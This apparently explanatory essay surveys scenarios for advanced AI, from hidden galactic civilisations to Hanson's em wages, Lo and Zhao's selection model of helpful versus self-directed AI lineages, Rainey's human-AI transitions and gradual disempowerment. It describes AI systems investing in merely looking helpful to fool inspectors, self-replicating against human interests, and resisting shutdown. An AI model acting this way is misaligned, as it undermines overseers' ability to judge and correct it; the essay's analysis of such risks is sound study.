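Failed searches are evidence against galaxies full of Dyson spheres, but they don't help decide whether other civilisations are compact or do not exist. Suppose someone starts with a 40% probability that there are no other civilisations, 40% that there are only compact ones and 20% that Type III civilisations are common nearby. Suppose also that a search would miss common Type III civilisations 5% of the time and would always find nothing in the other two cases. After a search finds nothing, the probability of common Type III civilisations falls to about 1%, and the other two rise to about 49% each. Those two remain equally likely because the search was certain to find nothing in either case. Ćirković accepts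 that the astronomical argument is inconclusive by itself.

A civilisation could also expand quietly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through a galaxy while using too little of its starlight for us to notice. In Hanson's 1998 model, even a rapid wave of colonists could leave little to see, because most would hurry after the frontier and those left behind would have no reason to start slow, visible projects. A region they had crossed could still contain untouched stars and a planet like ours.

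Compactness alone would hide a civilisation from anyone in another galaxy. Curtis and colleagues calculate that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, could confidently detect us with their method only after we had built Dyson spheres around the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light years. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun alone would be about ten times too faint. Searches of other galaxies can therefore test for the empire-state, but they provide almost no evidence about whether city-states exist.

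Ćirković also argues that efficiency would make a civilisation invisible, because a perfectly efficient one would let almost no energy escape, unlike a brightly lit city, which wastes light into the sky. But energy is conserved, so an efficient city-state that ran on all the light of its star would eventually have to radiate as much heat as a wasteful one, although it would get more thinking out of each joule.

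The city-state could make its heat harder to detect by releasing it at a lower temperature. A sphere that captured all the Sun's light at the Earth's distance would have a temperature of about 390 kelvins (120°C). At 30 kelvins, it would radiate mostly at wavelengths too long for WISE to detect, but it would have to be about 170 times as wide. A signal would take nearly two days to cross it, so the city-state would lose some of the compactness that was supposed to make it efficient.

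Astronomers looking for compact civilisations therefore have to search closer to Earth. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* recommends looking for faint signs of technology and for alien artefacts in the solar system, and cites a proposal to search spacecraft photographs of the Moon. Project Hephaistos could detect partial Dyson spheres around single stars, but it examined only about one in 40,000 of the Milky Way's roughly 200 billion stars. If 1,000 city-states with detectable spheres were scattered at random across the galaxy's stars, its sample would have had about a 2.5% chance of including at least one.

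## What would each account mean for human beings and their societies?

Long before a civilisation could enclose a star, machine intelligence might change how people earn a living, how long they live and who makes decisions for them. Writers on these changes make different kinds of claim. Kurzweil and Hanson predict what will happen, though Hanson does not recommend the future he predicts. A mathematical model shows only what would follow if its assumptions held. Economists who want an end to growth describe a society they would prefer, which may never exist.

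### Abundance and merger

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to start merging with machines in the 2030s. Nanorobots would travel through the capillaries into the brain and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers elsewhere. AI would find new medicines so quickly that each year of research would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. Solar power, indoor farms and 3D printers would make food, clothes and housing very cheap. He also expects machines to take over many jobs, and governments to start paying everyone a basic income.

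A merged mind might not stay mostly human for long. Suppose the outside computers start with the same capacity as the brain and double it every year. After ten years, the brain would supply about a tenth of one per cent of the total. Inherited drives could still direct the rest, but only if the brain kept setting the goals. A person who did most of her thinking on rented computers would depend on their owner, and might lose some of her ability to think if she stopped paying.

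Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects "radical abundance", in which people no longer feel trapped in a contest where one person's gain is another's loss. Cheap goods would remove many reasons to fight, but people would still compete for things machines can't make plentiful, such as houses on a particular beach or first place. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, worry that people would consume more and more because they had nothing else to live for. They compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. With 2023 estimates, this link weakened or even reversed, since language models can do parts of teachers' and therapists' work. They point to retirees as evidence that people can find purpose without a job. But most retirees have a pension and decades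 of work behind them, so their example may not apply to someone who never had a career.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a competitive economy of ems, software copies of human brains. He assumes that engineers will learn to scan and run brains before they can build equally capable minds from scratch. That now looks doubtful, because AI models already do useful work and nobody can emulate a human brain. But his argument about wages applies to any worker that companies can copy cheaply.

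Suppose that 1,000 programmers earn $40 an hour, and that the wage falls as their number N rises, because employers give them the most valuable work first:

wage = $40 × √(1,000 ÷ N)

Suppose also that an em can do the same job on hardware that costs $4 an hour to run. As long as the wage is above $4, somebody can profit by making another copy.

| Programmers | Hourly wage | Total wages per hour |
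|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 | $40,000 |
| 4,000 | $20 | $80,000 |
| 16,000 | $10 | $160,000 |
| 100,000 | $4 | $400,000 |

Copying stops at 100,000 programmers, when the wage only just covers the hardware. Total wages have risen tenfold, but all the money goes to whoever supplies the computers and electricity. A human programmer who needed $10 an hour to live would have quit once there were more than 16,000 competitors. The result would be the same even if most ems refused to make copies, since a single willing em needs only about 17 doublings to produce 100,000.

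*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. If companies can add AI workers faster than they can build factories, the economy will have many capable workers but too little equipment, and human wages could fall below what people need to survive even while output grows by 25% a year or more. Building factories faster would raise the demand for labour but might not protect wages, because an employer who could run another copy of an AI worker for $4 an hour would not pay a person more for the same work unless computers became scarce.

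People would always be relatively better at some tasks than at others, but that would not guarantee them a living. If a machine that costs $4 an hour processes ten forms an hour and a person processes one, an employer will pay the person at most 40 cents an hour. Customers who preferred a human nurse or musician might pay much more, but they would need an income of their own.

Ownership would therefore matter more than skill, because someone who owned nothing but her ability to work would have no income. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so. A $100,000 investment that grew as fast as the economy would be worth about $400 million after a year, as long as the courts still protected the investor's property.

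Hanson's forecast depends on weak control over copying. If every country enforced a law that let each em make only one copy a year, wages would stay above running costs for longer. Hanson thinks most ems would still find their lives worth living, whereas Bostrom feared such competition might eventually eliminate consciousness.

### When does selection keep AI helpful?

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this idea with a model in which natural selection acts on AI. An "instance" is a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A "lineage" consists of instances that share a policy, such as one company's family of models. In each generation, which lasts between three months and a year, an instance either does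 something useful for people, which reduces its growth by a fraction c, or devotes everything to making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed, and neither requires any intention.

To outcompete self-directed AI lineages, helpful ones need an advantage that their rivals do not share. Dependence on people does not guarantee one. If helpful AI makes people richer and they then buy more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages gain as much as helpful ones without using any resources to help people.

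In the model, helpfulness is an advantage because some failures affect a whole lineage. OpenAI, for example, reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, and one fault in the systems they shared could have stopped them all. The model assumes that such a failure occurs with probability p in each generation, and that people then restore some instances, preferring those that have been helpful. Helpfulness therefore works like insurance, as a small disadvantage in normal times but a large advantage after a disaster.

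Suppose that a shock comes once in 20 generations, that being helpful reduces an instance's growth by 10%, and that people restore every helpful instance and no others. Without that reduction, instances double in each normal generation.

- A wholly self-directed lineage doubles 19 times and then dies out in the shock.
- A wholly helpful lineage grows 1.8-fold in each normal generation and keeps its size in the shock.
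- A lineage that is helpful half the time grows 1.9-fold in each normal generation and loses half its instances in the shock.

After 20 generations, the half-helpful lineage is about 40% larger than the wholly helpful one. When people offer nothing except restoration, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

f = p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) ÷ (2s − 1)

Any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. The accuracy s is the chance that people restore a helpful instance, and also the chance that they refuse a self-directed one, so tossing a coin would give an s of one half. The term h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to what people can do for it. With the same shocks and costs as before, the formula gives:

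| Accuracy of human judgement (s) | AI's ability to restore itself (h) | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 25% of human ability | 26% |
| 100% | 53% of human ability or more | 0 |

Helpfulness can therefore disappear while people are still twice as good at repairs as the machines. Lo and Zhao describe two ways the machines could come to depend less on people. A lineage could put resources into repairing itself, and once this gave it more protection than using the same resources to help people, selection would switch abruptly from helpfulness to self-reliance. Or the number of instances could grow until human repairers had too little time for each one.

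People can avoid this problem by also rewarding helpful AI in normal times. If they judge whether an AI is helping with 80% accuracy, and helping slows an AI's growth by 10%, a reward of about 17% of normal growth is enough to make helping all the time the best strategy, however rare the shocks are.

### Who would do the judging?

All this requires somebody to find out which systems are helpful. This takes time and money, but if it makes AI more helpful, people who did none of the work benefit too. Economists call such a benefit a *public good*, and the usual problem is that everyone would rather let someone else pay for it.

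Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless judgement as inherited human types. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, careful people leave fewer descendants because only they bear the burden of judging carefully, and eventually too few remain to keep AI helpful. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful judgement can survive, but only if enough people already practise it. With fewer, AI is not helpful enough to outweigh that burden.

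Human evolution would take a very long time to make careful judgment of AI rare. If people who judged AI carefully had 1% fewer descendants per generation, their share of the population would take about 440 generations, or 11,000 years, to fall from 90% to 10%. Among companies, the same decline could take a few years if those that skipped expensive checks grew faster. But companies can change their policies, and governments can pay for inspections out of taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result.

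They find a similar problem with people's power to restrict AI, which they assume depends on how many people can manage without it. More reliable AI could weaken that power. Suppose that AI systems fail disastrously in 3% of human generations, that only self-sufficient people have children in those generations, and that self-sufficient people have 30% fewer children than others in normal times. Selection then favours a population in which 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, of people are self-sufficient. If the failures became ten times rarer, only 1% would be self-sufficient.

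Stricter penalties would not always help, because inspectors make mistakes. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge 10% of systems, and penalties reduce the growth of those they judge to be self-directed. Real compliance is the best strategy for a system only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is lower, systems do better by ignoring people. If it is higher, they do better by putting resources into looking helpful, because inspectors still penalise some honest systems by mistake. If the controls then ended and people stopped favouring helpful systems, the numbers of a fully helpful lineage would fall by more than 90% relative to self-directed rivals within 50 AI generations, assuming that helping reduced its growth by 5%.

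### Why some help may not be enough

AI could remain partly helpful and still drive people to extinction. In the model, the human population grows by itself, helpful AI speeds up this growth and self-directed AI slows it down. The more AI there is for each person, the larger both effects become. If they can grow without limit, the share of AI activity that has to be helpful for people to survive is:

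required share = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

If self-directed activity does as much harm as helpful activity does good, more than half of all activity must be helpful for people to benefit overall. In every row of the table above, the helpful share is half or less. If AI can also multiply without humans repairing it, and faster than people do, the human population eventually falls to zero.

If AI cannot restore itself at all, its dependence on people protects them. When the human population falls, people can repair less of the AI, so the next shocks destroy much of it and the population recovers. Human numbers may rise and fall, but they do not reach zero.

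In intermediate cases, chance can determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which AI could partly restore itself and people could repair more as their numbers grew. Within ten human generations, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth in 52% of the runs. In one such run, AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation, which held it back while the number of human repairers grew. In another run, AI suffered only one shock and grew too quickly, and the human population collapsed.

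Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them, but in 36.4% when people added a reward of 20% in normal times. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely the combinations are. The shocks are particularly uncertain because there is no record of failures that destroy every AI instance that people do not restore. A company that keeps a model's weights on a disk can restart the model years later.

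The model also measures the benefit of AI by human population growth. An AI would therefore count as harmful if it gave South Koreans long, happy lives and small families, and as helpful if it encouraged large families in a miserable society. The model is more useful for explaining why helpful behaviour might disappear than for judging whether people would be well off.

### Could people become parts of a larger organism?

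Lo and Zhao treat people and AI as separate populations, but evolution has sometimes combined separate organisms into one. Biologists call this a *major transition in individuality*. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Our cells descend from a merger of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy.

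Such a transition requires more than living together. The groups must differ from one another, reproduce as groups and have offspring that resemble them, so that natural selection can act on whole groups. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions can supply these features before the group has evolved any of its own. He calls this *ecological scaffolding*.

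In an experiment he reports, researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells, so that each community looked yellow. Every two days, they chose 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, both colours survived. Selection on communities had outweighed the green bacteria's faster growth, although the bacteria had no tendency to cooperate.

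Rainey thinks a simple rule could do the same for people and AI. Suppose the law required everyone to carry a personal AI, and parents to copy what their AI had learned onto their child's. Each person would form a pair with an AI, and the child's pair would resemble the parents'. If some pairs had more children than others, selection would act on the pair as a whole and make each partner more dependent on the other. Rainey warns that a government or religious group could serve its own goals by altering what passed from parent to child.

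This argument is weaker because personal AIs change much faster than human generations do. If updates and the child's own choices replaced 20% of the inherited settings every year, only about 0.4% would remain after 25 years. Children also copy their friends' technology. A law could require the inherited settings to be copied more exactly, but that would leave people with an AI decades out of date.

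*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) compares three ways a transition might come about. First, long-lasting AI systems that do not reproduce might change which people have children, although this alone would not create a new organism. Second, AI lineages that do reproduce might form lasting partnerships with people. Third, AI might become part of what parents pass on to their children, as in the example of the personal AI.

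He also suggests that businesses could start to reproduce. Companies already compete, but a successful one rarely produces a new company that closely resembles it. If an AI system contained a company's routines, training methods and decision rules, someone could copy it into a new office and recruit new staff. Markets would then favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful copies. This selection could be much faster than selection among families, and it would not require a law making everyone carry a device.

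People could lose a lot of autonomy in either case. In biology, a liver cell cannot leave the body and start its own line of descendants, and mitochondria have lost most of their genes to the nucleus. Rainey points out that the partner that starts a transition need not end up in control, and that people could become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria. In a business that copied itself, managers might hire, train and keep only people who followed the AI's instructions. In a pair that reproduced together, a person might be unable to have children without an approved AI.

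Both losses depend on people being unable to refuse. Unlike a mitochondrion, an employee can resign if other employers do not use the same system, and she can join a union or vote for different laws.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose control of society without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an attack by machines. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, and create and enforce laws. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to people's needs. A loss of control in one area can spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence elections.

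The process could begin while people still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

The political argument is that governments listen to people who can withhold something from them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI models process, compares a future automated state to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that earns its money from AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to look after its citizens. *Position* overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the last two. Norway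 earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. Its history supports the recommendation to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on workers.

A similar argument applies to culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the observation that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A religion that forbade farming would have died out with its followers. If machines did all the work, a society could survive even if its customs left its people helpless or childless. But people would still choose most of the stories and customs they adopted, unless machines became much better at manipulating them.

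Critics reply that shareholders, company boards and voters would keep their legal powers. AI systems that did what their owners asked could warn those owners of dishonest managers, and people could live on investments or money from taxes on AI. On this view, the greater danger is that a few people would own the machines and control everyone else.

Competition makes that reply less reassuring. Suppose human approval of important decisions makes a company grow 2% a year more slowly than a rival that leaves everything to AI. If the two started out equal, the company will be half as large as its rival after 35 years. Its owners might then give up their power to approve decisions, even though their AI had always obeyed them. A law requiring human approval everywhere would remove the disadvantage, but only if people could understand what they were approving.

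People could also lose influence suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which mixed teams of people and AI work best, so firms replace workers gradually as AI improves. In another case, firms use either people or machines but not both, and the human firms can disappear suddenly once machine production becomes cheaper. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people might keep enough essential jobs to have bargaining power.

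Some people doubt that disempowerment would be bad. Aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution, and most people are better off as a result. But that power passed to other people, who could use it to demand schools and pensions, and a handover to machines might benefit nobody if machines have no experiences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on how much we value making our own decisions. The loss would be permanent only if people lost every realistic way to regain control.

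### Would an economy without growth make AI safer?

O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI developed in an economy geared to endless growth will probably serve growth instead of people. Like the researchers who describe overshoot as a behavioural crisis, they blame the economic system more than human nature. They recommend *post-growth* policies, under which rich countries would aim for well-being, equality and a healthy environment instead of higher total output.

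The main idea is to replace optimising with *satisficing*, which means reaching several thresholds without pushing any one goal to an extreme. A government might want everyone to have a home, a doctor and a good school while the country stayed within limits on carbon and water. A second hospital would then not make up for a poisoned river. O'Neill and colleagues think an AI with such goals would be less dangerous than one that tried to maximise output.

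This would remove one reason for an AI to take ever more resources. But an AI that had to keep everyone fed for a thousand years would still have a reason to resist being switched off. Companies also train AI mostly to complete tasks and please customers, not to maximise national output, so changing the aims of the economy would affect the AI's goals only indirectly.

Caps on resources have a clearer effect. If a country limited its data centres to 100 terawatt-hours a year, doubling their efficiency would allow twice as much computing, but the rebound effect could not push electricity use above the limit. But companies could build their data centres in another country. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest taxing environmental damage, turning AI companies into non-profit organisations and placing AI development under an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.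 They prefer "tool AI", which helps people with particular problems, to agents that make their own decisions.

Supporters of rapid technological progress object that growth has produced nearly everything that makes life better and that markets organise it best. Growth has paid for much of modern medicine, and poor countries still need more of it, although post-growth economists direct their criticism at rich ones. Another objection is that no planner can process enough information to replace market prices. O'Neill and colleagues answer that advanced AI might remove this limit by working out what people need and offering them several plans to vote on. Relying on advanced AI fits badly with their preference for simple tools. If citizens could not check the plans, the system that wrote them would have enormous influence, and the result might closely resemble gradual disempowerment.

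### What the accounts recommend now

Kurzweil wants AI development to continue, with safeguards against misuse, because he expects it to cure diseases and end poverty. Hanson's forecast implies that people should own something besides their ability to work before machines can do their jobs. O'Neill and colleagues would prefer to guarantee everyone a job, because they worry that a basic income would leave people without a purpose. The token tax could help pay for either a job guarantee or a basic income. These proposals assume that wages may stop supporting most people, and they would be useful even if a singularity never came.

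Lo and Zhao recommend building institutions that can recognise helpful AI and direct resources to it while people still influence which systems multiply. The biologists who warn of evolvable AI also want humans to control its reproduction, but Lo and Zhao add that helpfulness may fade once the controls end unless it still brings an advantage. Rainey's warning implies that parents, not governments, should control anything a child's AI inherits. Kulveit and his co-authors want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing and find ways to protect it. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan.

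Apart from Kurzweil and Hanson, these writers agree that people must remain able to judge AI systems and refuse them. A tax-funded inspectorate would be a reasonable start. Everyone would share the cost, so nobody would gain by leaving the work to others. The inspectors would need practice working without the systems they tested. Hospitals and power companies would need staff who could keep essential services running if an AI had to be switched off.

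The two accounts disagree most sharply about pace. O'Neill and colleagues would cap the energy and computing that AI uses, even if this slowed AI's development. Kurzweil believes that delaying medical research means people die of diseases that AI could have cured.
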